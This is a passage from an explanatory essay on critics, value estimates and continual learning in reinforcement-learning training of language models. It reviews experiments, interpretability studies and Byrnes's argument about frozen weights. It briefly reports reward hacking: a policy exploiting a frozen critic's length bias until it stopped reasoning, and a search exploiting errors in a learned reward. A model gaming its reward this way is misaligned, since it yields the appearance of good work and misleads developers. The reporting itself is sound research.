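Developers normally delete the critic after training. Li and colleagues tried using it as the reward instead. They first taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate 45,000 worked solutions, then trained it with PPO, using a program to check the answers in about 560,000 attempts. They then froze the critic and continued training the policy with the critic's output as its only reward.

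They measured how often the critic rated a correct attempt above an incorrect one, where guessing would give 50%. After seeing 256 tokens of each attempt, it was right 96% of the time. But most of this accuracy came from recognizing which problems were easy, which GRPO's group mean also measures. When both attempts were at the same problem, the critic started near chance, reached 60% after 1,024 tokens and 84% after 4,096. The critic can judge an attempt in progress, which GRPO cannot do, but it judged poorly until much of the reasoning was written.

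The critic also rated longer answers lower even when they were equally correct, and the policy learned to exploit this bias. When Li and colleagues used the critic's raw rating as the reward, the policy's answers became 73% shorter within 100 updates and it stopped reasoning. They used 512 checked attempts to correct the rating for length, and converted it to pass or fail. The corrected result agreed with the checking program on 93.4% of those attempts.

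They then compared the policies after 300 updates on three mathematics tests and one science test:

| Training after the starting point | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 40.0% |
| PPO with checked answers | 41.8% |
| Frozen critic, no checked answers | 41.1% |

Ordinary PPO gained only 1.8 points, so this comparison couldn't have revealed a large difference between the methods. The time savings are clearer, since an update took 421 seconds with the frozen critic and 582 seconds with PPO, which keeps training its critic.

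The frozen critic can also evaluate an attempt that never reaches an answer. When Li and colleagues stopped attempts at 4,096 tokens, about half were unfinished. The frozen-critic version averaged 47.6% on mathematics during training, compared with 46.6% for PPO under the same limit. It used 264 GPU-hours (hours of running one graphics processor) instead of 327. The method failed with a limit of 1,024 tokens. The policy solved more of its training problems, but its score on separate test problems fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

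Li and colleagues call the method reward-free, although the critic learned from the 560,000 checked attempts. They showed that a critic can store what it learned from outcomes and apply it to unfinished work. Sutskever hoped for something close to this when he described abandoning a hopeless approach after a thousand steps. But this critic was reliable only for attempts that resembled those it had learned from, and the experiment covered only one small model trained on mathematics.

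### Changing the number of attempts

Wei and colleagues noticed that most earlier comparisons used a single batch size (the number of attempts per update). They suspected that which method was better would depend on batch size, as it had in their control experiments. They carried out more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models.

One set of runs trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with answers of up to 4,096 tokens. The other trained a 4-billion-parameter model to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. Each terminal task allowed up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens, and hidden tests checked the result. PPO and GRPO used the same rule for updating the actor and differed in how they calculated advantages. Wei and colleagues also tried versions of PPO that relied on bootstrapping to different degrees. These were some of the average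 test scores:

| Task | Attempts per update | GRPO | Best PPO version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3% | 43.0% |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3% | 45.2% |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5% | 47.3% |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3% | 48.1% |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1% | 48.2% |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1% | 33.8% |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9% | 38.8% |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9% | 39.1% |

PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points at the two smallest batch sizes on mathematics, and by as much as 5.9 points on terminal tasks. The table slightly favours PPO because it shows the best of two or three PPO versions at each batch size. At 2,048 attempts per update on the terminal tasks, GRPO and both PPO versions scored within 0.6 points of each other. On mathematics, the PPO version that relied most on bootstrapping fell behind GRPO from 1,024 attempts onwards, while the versions that relied on it less ended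 level with GRPO.

The critic saved computing when each update used few attempts. On terminal tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update did about as well as GRPO with 512, and it used 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The PPO figure leaves out the critic's initial training, which took about 50 GPU-hours and was shared by all the PPO runs on these tasks. Adding all of that training to this one run brings its total to 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's. With 2,048 attempts per update, however, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less computing.

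The critic was more useful on longer and more complicated tasks. GRPO matched the versions of PPO that bootstrapped less at 256 or 1,024 attempts on mathematics, but not until 2,048 on terminal tasks. The experiments on control tasks better isolated the effect of length. When a simulated two-legged runner had 5 steps per attempt, GRPO overtook every version of PPO by 16 attempts per update. With 200 steps, two of the three PPO versions still outperformed GRPO at 65,536 attempts per update.

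The critics in the language-model runs had access to reference solutions or the hidden tests. To check whether this gave PPO an unfair advantage, Wei and colleagues also trained mathematics critics without the extra information. By the last token, the informed critic accounted for 97% of the variation in reward, compared with 53% for the uninformed one. Yet the policies they trained scored within 0.3 points of each other on average, so a much more accurate critic made almost no difference to the policy, at least on short mathematics problems. Wei and colleagues didn't report the same check for terminal tasks, where it would matter more.

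Both language models were small by 2026 standards, and Wei and colleagues didn't vary the size of the actor or the critic. Each terminal result came from a single training run that they evaluated eight times, which measures the noise in the test but not the variation between training runs. Every run within a setting had the same number of updates, so a larger batch meant more experience as well as less noise in each update. The two kinds of task differed in their models, rewards and training, so the later crossover on terminal tasks can't be attributed to length alone.

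De Oliveira and colleagues had drawn the more one-sided conclusion that learned critics "remain essential for long-horizon tasks". They compared PPO with GRPO and other critic-free methods on five standard control problems, with ten runs of each. PPO did substantially better on all of them except CartPole, a short pole-balancing task, where it often reached the maximum score and then got worse. They attributed this decline to excessive training.

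De Oliveira and colleagues tested GRPO under less favourable conditions than it would have in language model training. Each group consisted of eight episodes running in parallel, rather than repeated attempts from one starting point. Their GRPO also updated only after whole episodes, while PPO could update after 128 steps. Eight attempts is a very small batch, and Wei and colleagues also found that PPO usually did better at small batch sizes. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, but "essential" is too strong a word for what de Oliveira and colleagues found, because they didn't test whether thousands of attempts per update would have closed the gap.

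### Where attempts cannot be repeated

For the language-model tasks in these experiments, a critic reduces the number of attempts a model needs, so whether it is worth training depends on how much time and compute each attempt takes. None of the experiments found a skill that a model could learn only with a critic. This is evidence against the claim that general intelligence needs a critic in principle, but it is weak evidence because the longest attempts took hours at most and a program could check the results.

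A better argument for critics is that GRPO seems to need more attempts per update as tasks get longer. On terminal tasks, it matched training with a critic at 2,048 attempts per update, and those attempts averaged fewer than 30 turns. If the number grew in proportion to length, a task 100 times longer would need about 200,000 attempts per update, or 40 million over a run of 200 updates. No company could make that many attempts at a year-long project. The theory of Wei and colleagues allows growth of this kind but does not predict it, and two data points from different tasks are a poor basis for extrapolation.

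Training a critic for such a project would be hard too. Before Wei and colleagues trained their terminal agent, its critic learned from 16,000 finished attempts. The critic that Li and colleagues froze had learned from hundreds of thousands of final outcomes. A critic for year-long projects would have to learn from far fewer outcomes, either by generalizing from shorter tasks or by bootstrapping over long periods, and PPO's bootstrapping went wrong on long answers.

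Developers can also get feedback on intermediate steps without training a value function, because a language model can resume from any point in its own text. If it continues a half-finished proof eight times and succeeds six times, the value of that half-finished proof is roughly 0.75. Yang and colleagues describe researchers who labelled the steps of mathematical solutions this way, although one group found the labels often worse than human ones. The method multiplies the number of attempts, but it works wherever a developer can save the situation and return to it. A developer can often do that with a proof or a copy of some software, but not with a negotiation, a patient or a company. An agent that has to learn from those would need to judge its progress from a single attempt. It could use a learned critic, or it might use whatever ability to judge progress the language model had already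 gained from text.

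## Whether language models contain a critic of their own

A language model may already be able to judge its own progress, because doing so would help it predict text in which people notice that a calculation has gone wrong or that a plan is working. If so, developers may not need to train a separate critic.

The claim that a model contains a critic can mean any of these:

- A researcher can predict success from the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it works.
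- The model uses such a signal to choose what to write next.
- The signal changes the model's weights, so that the model does better next time.

Suppose a courier grips her handlebars harder when a shift is going badly. A researcher could use her grip to predict her pay even if it had no effect on her riding. If the tension in her grip makes her turn around and try another street, it improves today's shift. But to do what a critic does in training, the tension would have to change her habits, so that she avoids the bad street next month.

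### Reading output scores as action values

Before a language model picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed that this formula has the same form as the best policy in a standard kind of reinforcement learning, in which the agent gets credit for keeping its choices varied as well as for reward:

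$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\beta}, \qquad V(s) = \beta \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

$Q$ is the action value, $V$ is the value of the situation, and $\beta$ sets how random the policy is. If we treat the logits as action values, the formula fits any language model, and we can work backwards to a reward that would make those values correct. The reward for a token is its action value minus the value of the text that results, apart from a term that penalizes straying from a reference model.

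The argument assumes that each token has only one possible result, that no reward follows the end of the text, and that the policy is the best one for its reward. Since we choose the reward to fit the policy, the last assumption always holds, even for a model that writes gibberish. So the result doesn't show that a model's logits predict success at anything a person wants.

The logits also don't determine the value of a situation. As with the courier's two turns, adding the same number to every logit changes the value calculated from them but not the probabilities. Pretraining depends only on the probabilities, so a TD error calculated from a pretrained model's logits could be meaningless.

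Researchers who want proper value estimates from a language model add to its ordinary training. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined next-token prediction with a temporal-difference (TD) term. According to *Q-SFT* (2024), learning values is very different from predicting tokens and usually requires an extra output with newly initialized weights.

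The logits are more informative when the training data includes judgements of quality. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred, without a separate reward model or critic. Rafailov and colleagues proved that comparing the trained model's probabilities with the original model's gives an advantage for every token:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

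The right-hand side has the form of a TD error. It is the advantage under the reward the model has learned, and how well that reward matches people's real preferences depends on the data.

"From r to Q*" tests DPO's token scores on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model trained to summarize Reddit posts. In one example, a correct summary was altered to say that a job applicant was offered $250,000 instead of $38,000, and a management position instead of an entry-level one. The token scores picked out both errors, although DPO had used only comparisons of whole summaries. The paper shows this on a few examples and does not measure an error rate.

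They also made the model search for the most probable summary by keeping several partial summaries at each step. Keeping five improved its win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, which suggests that the search was exploiting errors in the learned reward.

A stronger claim is that pretraining alone teaches a model useful action values. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a proof of this for one learning objective. The proof assumes that the training text comes from nearly optimal experts. Ordinary web text contains many mistakes and hasty comments, so a likely token isn't always a good choice.

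### What passes backwards during training

In *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) ask why critic-free training works on long answers even though GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit. They suggest that information about value passes backwards through the network each time its weights change.

To update a network, training software works backwards from the result and calculates how a small change in each activation would have affected it. Suppose a system's state is a single number that doubles at the next step, and the reward is three times the final state. Raising the state by 0.1 would raise the next state by 0.2 and the reward by 0.6. The backward calculation multiplies 3 by 2 to get a sensitivity of 6, without estimating the value of any state.

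The derivation has four main steps:

1. In a smooth system with random noise from outside, the sensitivity of the return to the current state is, on average, the gradient of the value function: $\mathbb{E}[\partial R_t / \partial s_t \mid s_t = s] = \partial V(s)/\partial s$.
2. If the policy adds noise of a fixed shape to a smooth action, the usual policy-gradient update has the same average as an update that follows the slope of the reward. Asadulaev and colleagues use this to connect GRPO to the smooth system.
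3. A language model chooses separate tokens, which breaks the chain, since a tiny change in an activation usually leaves the chosen token unchanged. But attention, the mechanism by which a transformer uses earlier positions, provides another path for the backward signal.
4. The part of the signal lost at a token is at most $C\sqrt{H/\log |V|}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the model's choice (how uncertain it is), $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $C$ is a constant that depends on the network.

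With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bound is about $0.07C$ when the model gives one token a 99% chance and another 1%, and about $0.25C$ when two tokens are equally likely. The approximation is therefore weakest when the model is choosing between different approaches, which may be when accurate credit assignment matters most. The constant $C$ could also be large.

Even when the approximation is good, the backward signal doesn't add information about which step was wrong. In the failed multiplication of 23 × 17, GRPO gave the correct product and the mistake the same credit, −0.58. The backward calculation can trace how earlier activations affected later tokens, but it starts from that same credit.

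A value gradient also differs from a value, as a hill's slope at a point differs from its height there. The gradient makes lasting changes to the weights, but the software discards it after each update, so it cannot store an estimate for later attempts as a critic does.

Asadulaev and colleagues tested their idea on 20 versions of OLMo-2 1B saved during pretraining. Each version had to copy a label (A, B, C or D) from its prompt, and its reward was the probability it gave to the right label. They calculated a score for each version by multiplying the strength of its usable value-gradient signal by how much reward it could still gain, then trained each version for 10 to 30 updates with GRPO. The score had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the average improvement. When they combined the score with each version's reward before training, the correlation with the final reward was about 0.73.

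They describe the set-up as partly a toy. The answer was a single token, so the test couldn't show whether the backward signal helps assign credit over a long attempt. They also count PPO as critic-free, although it normally trains a critic. Their hypothesis might explain why critic-free training works better than expected, but a test on answers thousands of tokens long would be much more informative.

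### TD errors inside Llama

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for TD errors in Llama 3 70B while it learned from rewards in its prompt, with its weights fixed. In each round of a small game, the model chose left or right twice and received a reward that depended on both choices. It played 100 games of 30 rounds, with random choices in the first seven rounds, and its prompt included the results of earlier rounds.

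Llama 3 70B did better than chance and often found the best route, while the 8-billion-parameter version didn't improve. A Q-learning program predicted the larger model's choices better than a program that used only immediate rewards.

The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features, only a few of which are active at once. The best-matching feature, in layer 34 of 80, had a correlation of 0.58 with the Q-learning program's TD error. That accounts for about a third of the variation, and choosing the best match from so many features inflates the figure.

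The better evidence came from changing the model, which showed that Llama was using the TD feature, at least in this game. Setting that feature to zero made Llama play significantly worse and less like a Q-learner. Zeroing the least correlated feature in the same layer didn't make its play less like a Q-learner's. Forcing the TD feature to a strongly negative value also weakened the later features that tracked action values.

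In another test, Llama predicted the moves of a Q-learning agent exploring a five-by-five grid. Its predictions were better when the prompt included the real rewards than when it included random ones. Turning off four features whose correlation with the TD error was at least 0.75 made the predictions significantly worse. This is a very small version of the imitator Byrnes imagined, but a short grid game doesn't settle his doubts about imitating a million steps of learning.

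Llama also had TD-like features in a task without rewards. The researchers gave it a random walk through a network of named points and asked it to predict the next point. Turning off the best-matching feature reduced Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. The feature tracked errors in predicting which points would come up later, so a TD-like signal isn't necessarily about reward, which is also true of dopamine in rats.

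These signals affect what the model does next and help it learn within a prompt, but they don't change its weights. The results also come from one model and a few small tasks, each of which needed its own autoencoder.

### Predicting success from activations

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of success in six open reasoning models during ordinary problem-solving. They cut each model's reasoning into pieces that ended in a possible answer, then trained a probe, a very small network, to predict from the model's activations whether that answer was right.

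They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the probe gives a random correct answer a higher score than a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter model:

| Probe trained on | School mathematics | Competition mathematics (MATH) | AIME | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
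| Logic puzzles | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

A probe trained on one kind of mathematics usually worked on another, but no probe did well on logic puzzles. The predicted probabilities were also unreliable on unfamiliar problems. For the probe trained on MATH, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates rose from 3 percentage points on MATH to 28 on AIME. An internal judge for general intelligence would have to work on tasks much less familiar than these.

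The activations were also informative before the model had finished an answer. The probe was 65% accurate a tenth of the way through a piece of reasoning, compared with 79% at its peak. This resembles a critic's forecast, though some of the accuracy may come from recognizing easy problems, as with the frozen critic of Li and colleagues.

The models didn't make full use of this information. When Zhang and colleagues stopped a model as soon as the probe rated an answer likely enough to be correct, the model used up to 24% fewer tokens without losing accuracy.

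Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, used TD learning to train a probe to predict final success from the units in a layer, then removed the probe's least important inputs. They found that less than 1% of the layer's units were enough for the prediction, and called these units "value neurons".

To find out whether the model needed these units, they set 1% of the units in one layer to zero in a reward-trained model with 7 billion parameters, and repeated this for four layers. It normally solved 75.2% of the problems in MATH500. These were the average results:

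| Units set to zero | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| "Value neurons" | 20.3% |
| Random units | 74.6% |
| Units most useful for predicting the next token | 76.4% |
| Units chosen by a standard measure of importance (Wanda) | 65.8% |

Removing the "value neurons" in one layer cut the score to 1.2%. Removing them in another cut it to 37.0% but had little effect on two tests of factual recall. This is causal evidence that the units matter for reasoning, but weaker evidence that they matter because they represent value, because a model that had lost only its judgement should still solve many easy problems. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, partly because some of the selected units may simply have unusually large activations.

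They also trained a probe to predict TD errors. To get the training data, they had the model continue from the end of each paragraph several times and measured how its success rate changed. They then used the probe to choose among four possible continuations at each step. Across three models, the probe's choices solved an average of 72.3% of the problems, compared with 66.1% for random choices.

### Written checks and backtracking

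Reasoning models often write "wait", reject an answer and try again. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how this works in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*. They used reinforcement learning to train the model to reach a target number from a few others using arithmetic, such as making 28 from 20, 14 and 40. The model wrote out each attempt and then marked whether it worked.

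The model has 576 attention heads, the parts that carry information between positions. Lee and colleagues turned off three of them on 300 problems the model had solved. In nearly all cases, the model then failed to recognize its correct solution and kept searching, so the check affected what it did next.

The base model had a similar mechanism before any reward training, but it was spread over more heads. In a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, turning off the corresponding heads usually made the model reject a correct solution at first and then correct itself, which suggests it had other ways of checking.

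This check compares a finished calculation with a number in the prompt. It is more like the program that gives the reward than a critic, which has to predict success before the result is available. Most useful work has no such number to check against.

*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) also provides causal evidence about confidence. It identified a direction in the activations that corresponds to confidence. Pushing the activations in that direction after a model had proposed an answer led to 4.18 fewer further proposals and 1,323 fewer tokens, averaged over three models. Accuracy fell little or not at all, so many of the extra checks had probably been unnecessary. Pushing the activations the other way produced more proposals.

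A language model's stated confidence can be a poor predictor of whether it will solve a problem. Xu and colleagues asked four models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters how confident they were of solving problems from two sets. The models' answers predicted success with an average AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. The length of the question alone gave 0.62, and the "value neurons" gave 0.67, though the last figure is slightly inflated because the researchers chose the number of neurons that worked best. Larger models may judge themselves better, but these results are a reason to test a model's self-assessment before relying on it.

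### Judging with the actor's own weights

These experiments weaken the claim that a critic must be a separate network. AlphaGo Zero already used one network as both actor and critic, and in language models a small probe can get useful forecasts from the policy's own activations.

But researchers had to train the probes on examples marked as successes or failures to turn the policy's activations into forecasts. Xu and colleagues even trained their value probe with TD learning, so it was a small critic that took those activations as input. This supports letting a critic share the policy's network more than it supports skipping the critic's training.

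The main objection to a shared network is that a judge with the actor's weights may have the actor's misconceptions. A model that wrongly calculates 23 × 7 as 151 may get 151 again when it checks. Suppose an actor makes mistakes on 20% of problems. If the judge shares none of the actor's misconceptions and catches 80% of the mistakes, errors remain on 4% of problems. If it misses half of the mistakes because it shares the misconceptions behind them, and catches 80% of the rest, errors remain on 12%.

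Using the model's confidence as its reward could make this worse, because training would reinforce confident mistakes. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) identifies a related problem in open-ended writing, where rewarding a model for text it already considers probable biases it towards trivial output.

The objection is plausible, but these experiments don't measure how often an actor and its internal judge make the same mistake. Some of them suggest the overlap is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues' probes could often distinguish a model's wrong answers from its right ones, so the activations must have contained some sign of the errors.

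Even a critic in a separate network may start with the actor's misconceptions, because developers often initialize it from a language model much like the actor. Real outcomes can then correct the critic. They could also correct a judge inside the actor, but each correction might change how the actor behaves.

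## Whether a trained language model can go on learning

Developers normally freeze a language model's weights before release, and real outcomes can correct its judgement only if something changes those weights. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes argues that no amount of saved text makes up for frozen weights. His argument applies to any frozen network, with or without a critic.

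### What a frozen network would have to imitate

Byrnes describes a model that imitates a Q-network playing Breakout. The Q-network improved through millions of changes to its weights. To keep improving as the Q-network did, the imitator would have to reproduce the effect of those changes using only its activations.

Byrnes cites von Oswald and colleagues (2022) on how a transformer can imitate a few steps of gradient descent, the standard way of updating weights, while it reads a prompt. If each layer could imitate one step, a network with 80 layers could imitate 80 steps in one forward pass, the single run through all the layers that produces the next token. A learner that makes a million updates takes 12,500 times as many steps.

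He applies the same reasoning to people. He thinks a language model can imitate a man called Joe both as he is today and as he would be after a month of studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. But he thinks it can't imitate how Joe changes during that month well enough to learn a subject that is missing from its training data. He also says that no system of notes could let a 15-year-old do the work of a world expert without the 20 years of learning in between.

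Byrnes warns against concluding from the post that language models are stupid or that they can't scale to superintelligence. The post also leaves open whether updating a language model's weights could let it learn continually. In the comments he listed some stronger beliefs that the post doesn't fully argue for, and admitted he had been "a bit sloppy" in moving between them. One is that reward training can't teach a frozen network to learn continually either. This belief matters more in practice, because developers have trained all the leading models by reward.

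### Linear algebra from a prompt

Suppose a developer removes every trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, from a model's training data, then puts several linear algebra textbooks in the trained model's prompt. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model could not answer tricky questions that the books don't cover or develop the subject further.

In linear algebra, a reader can't follow an explanation of eigenvectors without understanding matrix multiplication, or understand matrix multiplication without knowing what a matrix is. A student spends weeks on the early chapters, and her brain changes as she studies, so she already understands the earlier ideas when she reaches eigenvectors. A trained language model's weights don't change, and it has one forward pass for each token it writes to interpret the unfamiliar words.

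The order of the layers makes this harder. In a transformer, information moves forwards through the text and upwards through the layers, but never down. Layer 4 at the 72nd token can't use what layer 7 computed at the 12th. If the model needs seven layers to compute the meaning of "matrix", its first six layers can't use that meaning anywhere in the prompt.

One researcher in the discussion agreed that current models would fail this test, but thought further scaling might be enough. A model that reasons in writing feeds its conclusions back in as new tokens, which are input to the first layer. For example, the last layers might produce the idea that a matrix is a way of transforming space, which the model would write out as a short explanation. The early layers could then start from that explanation.

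If only the number of serial steps matters, a trained model can go on learning by writing tokens. An 80-layer model that writes 12,500 tokens runs a million layers in sequence. But each token is a choice from about 100,000, so it carries at most 17 bits back to the early layers, and all of them together carry about 26 kilobytes. A small network with a million weights, stored at 16 bits each, holds 2 megabytes. A learner that changes its weights has much more room for what it learns, although it may not need all of it.

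Byrnes replied that written reasoning only makes the textbook longer. The books already explain matrices well, and he thinks no text could explain eigenvectors, within one forward pass, to a model that had not been trained on linear algebra. The researcher answered that reward training could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, and to detect when an explanation had failed and try another. This might be slow and messy, as it was when humans invented linear algebra.

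Another reader suggested that the weights only need to contain a rule for learning, which would build up an understanding of the new subject in the activations. Byrnes accepts that this could work in principle for a network with a working memory of a billion numbers, but he doubts that training would ever find such a rule or that anyone could afford to run it. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, he points out that researchers rarely search for whole learning algorithms because testing each large one takes an expensive training run. That is a good objection to trying out rules one at a time, as evolution did, but it is weaker against a network that picks up a learning rule during ordinary training, because gradient descent improves the rule gradually within a single run.

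Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has tried the linear algebra experiment. He finds indirect support for his prediction in reports that language models do worst on private software whose many interdependent parts appear nowhere on the internet. Researchers could run a similar test on Talkie, a language model trained without modern data, by giving it textbooks on later discoveries.

### Training a model on another learner's history

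Laskin and colleagues (2022) tried to make a frozen network learn from reward. They called their method algorithm distillation, and it works like this:

1. A reinforcement-learning algorithm learns many related tasks from scratch. The researchers record its whole history on each one, from clumsy early attempts to skilled later ones.
2. A transformer learns to predict each action from a long stretch of this history, which covers many attempts and their rewards.
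3. The researchers freeze the transformer and give it a new task. Its own attempts and rewards become its input.

Algorithm distillation is meant to teach the network how attempts get better, whereas Decision Transformer learned what good attempts look like. Laskin and colleagues reported that the frozen network improved on new tasks and needed less experience than the algorithm it had learned from.

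Byrnes thinks this result is misleading, and says that research of this kind seldom distinguishes between learning a skill from a teacher and learning how to learn. He imagines watching a friend take an hour and 20 attempts to beat the boss in a video game, then using the same strategy to beat it himself on the second try. He would have learned to beat the boss, but not to learn faster. Similarly, if every task is to find a hidden goal in a small room, a network could learn in training to search the room and return to wherever it found a reward. It would appear to learn a new task when it was only identifying which of a familiar set of tasks it had been given.

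Byrnes proposes testing this by cutting off the recorded history well before the teacher reached its best performance, training the network on what remained, and seeing whether it went on to beat the best performance in that data. A real reinforcement-learning algorithm does this routinely. Byrnes suspects that researchers would have made such a result the centre of their papers if they had found one.

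A commenter offered *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* as a counterexample. In it, a network trained on a PPO agent's histories from one task, with the inputs and actions scrambled in many ways, and then improved on different tasks. The commenter read one graph as showing that the network had surpassed the PPO agent. Byrnes objected that the network had probably trained on later and better parts of that agent's history, and the commenter conceded the point.

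The same commenter gave a better example, OmniRL, a newer system trained on many randomly generated tasks. It adapts to quite different tasks and keeps improving with experience, but it does not beat a decent PPO agent trained specifically for the task. Another reader trained a small network to imitate a standard rule for choosing among slot machines. Although the network saw only 50 steps at a time in training, it continued to learn correctly up to step 100.

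These examples are evidence that a frozen network can carry out a learning rule, at least a simple one. The slot-machine rule only requires keeping track of how often each machine was tried and how much it paid. In experiments by Demircan and colleagues, Llama 3 70B also learned a two-choice game from rewards in its prompt. None of these tasks requires the network to invent an idea and then use it to invent another, so the results don't refute Byrnes's main claim.

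### Notes and further training

Suppose the courier could not form lasting memories but kept an excellent notebook. She could look up which bridge closes at six and which customers never answer the door. The notebook would help her much less with balancing a loaded bicycle in the wind, because that skill comes from changes in her brain.

Language-model products already keep notebooks of this kind, saving notes and summaries and adding them to later prompts. *Prosaic Continual Learning* expects this to become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, because newer models use their notes better and find information in long prompts more reliably. It also describes a common failure in which the model Kimi K2.5 keeps bringing up irrelevant saved notes. For many jobs, good notes may be enough. One participant in the discussion with Byrnes argued that AI research might need little more, since the fields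 it draws on are already well developed and models know them from training.

Developers can also change the weights from time to time. One commenter imagined a million copies of a model each gathering a week of experience, which the developer would then use to train the next version. The series of models would learn continually even though no single copy did. Byrnes thinks this is equivalent to a model that updates itself, so it counts as continual learning if it works.

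Cursor, a company that makes coding software, has come close to this. It uses reinforcement learning on real users' sessions to train its Composer model, and has updated the model as often as every five hours. This shows that language models can learn after release, but it doesn't refute Byrnes's argument, because improving at a job the model already does is easier than building up a new field of knowledge.

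Repeated training can make a network forget what it learned earlier or lose the ability to learn new things. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* explains that developers have long avoided the first problem, catastrophic forgetting, by training on a fixed mixture of data instead of one task after another. They could keep mixing old data with new, but each update would then take more computation. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, 2026) concludes that even large language models become worse at adapting to new data if training goes on long enough. This happened even when the mixture of data stayed the same, so avoiding sudden changes of task would not prevent it. A company can avoid this problem by training each new version from scratch, but that isn't an option for an agent that has to learn for decades with one set of weights.

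### Turning a document into weights

Doc-to-LoRA, which the company Sakana AI published in February 2026, avoids most of the delay of further training. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to adjust a model. The original weight matrix $W$ stays fixed, and the model adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many.

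Developers usually find $B$ and $A$ through thousands of small training steps. Doc-to-LoRA uses a second network, called a hypernetwork, that reads a document and produces them in one step. The hypernetwork has been trained on many examples to approximate the result of those training steps. The language model can then use the document's contents without having the document in its prompt.

A commenter cited this work against Byrnes, who replied that it was a cool idea but not "real" continual learning. Byrnes is right about a single use of the method, because the adapter stores what the model could already get from reading the document. If the model could not understand the linear algebra textbook, the adapter would store very little understanding of it.

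Using the hypernetwork repeatedly could in principle get around the limit on serial steps that Byrnes's argument depends on. If the hypernetwork turned the first chapter into weights, the model's early layers would already encode the concept of a matrix when it read the second. Whether this works in practice depends on how much a small adapter can hold and whether mistakes build up from one chapter to the next. Another commenter suggested that a larger adapter could hold more.

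### Deciding what to keep

Someone or something also has to choose what a model should learn from. Byrnes notes that a model can't improve just by training on its own output. For a policy $\pi$ that trains on its own unedited samples, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(x)\right] = \sum_x \nabla_\theta \pi(x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The same fact explains why subtracting a baseline does not bias the policy gradient. If the developer favours likely samples, the model does change, but only by becoming more confident. Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and each round of training squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. After three rounds the first answer has a probability of 0.96, though the model has learned nothing about which answer is right.

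The model could instead think for a long time, write up its best conclusion and train only on that. Byrnes thinks this might help a little at first, but that the model would eventually train on one of its own mistakes, become confident in it and make further mistakes based on it. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that a system left alone for centuries would need some way to select which new ideas to keep based on their consequences.

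Small differences in the quality of this selection matter a lot when ideas build on one another. Suppose 1% of a model's new ideas are wrong and it keeps them all. If a conclusion depends on 100 of them, there is a 37% chance that all 100 are correct. If a check catches 99% of the wrong ideas, the chance rises to 99%.

Selection of this kind is a simple form of learning from reward. Suppose a developer has the model write many answers, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. On average, the first update is in the direction

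$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[r(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(x)\right]$$

where $r(x)$ is 1 for an answer that the developer keeps and 0 for one that the developer throws away. This is REINFORCE without a baseline, so a model can learn from selected experience without a critic.

Byrnes's argument therefore supports the need for a working rule for updating weights more directly than the need for a critic. The limit on serial steps has nothing to do with value, and a model that updated its weights only to predict text better would not face it. Byrnes expects that continual learning, when somebody invents it, will use "gradient descent steps and/or TD learning steps and/or whatever else".

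The argument from delayed rewards still supports using a critic in open-ended research, since mathematicians may not find out whether a new definition is useful until they have spent years building on it. But other researchers' opinions, or a language model's own written assessment, might provide some of the feedback that a critic would.

### Learning unfamiliar games

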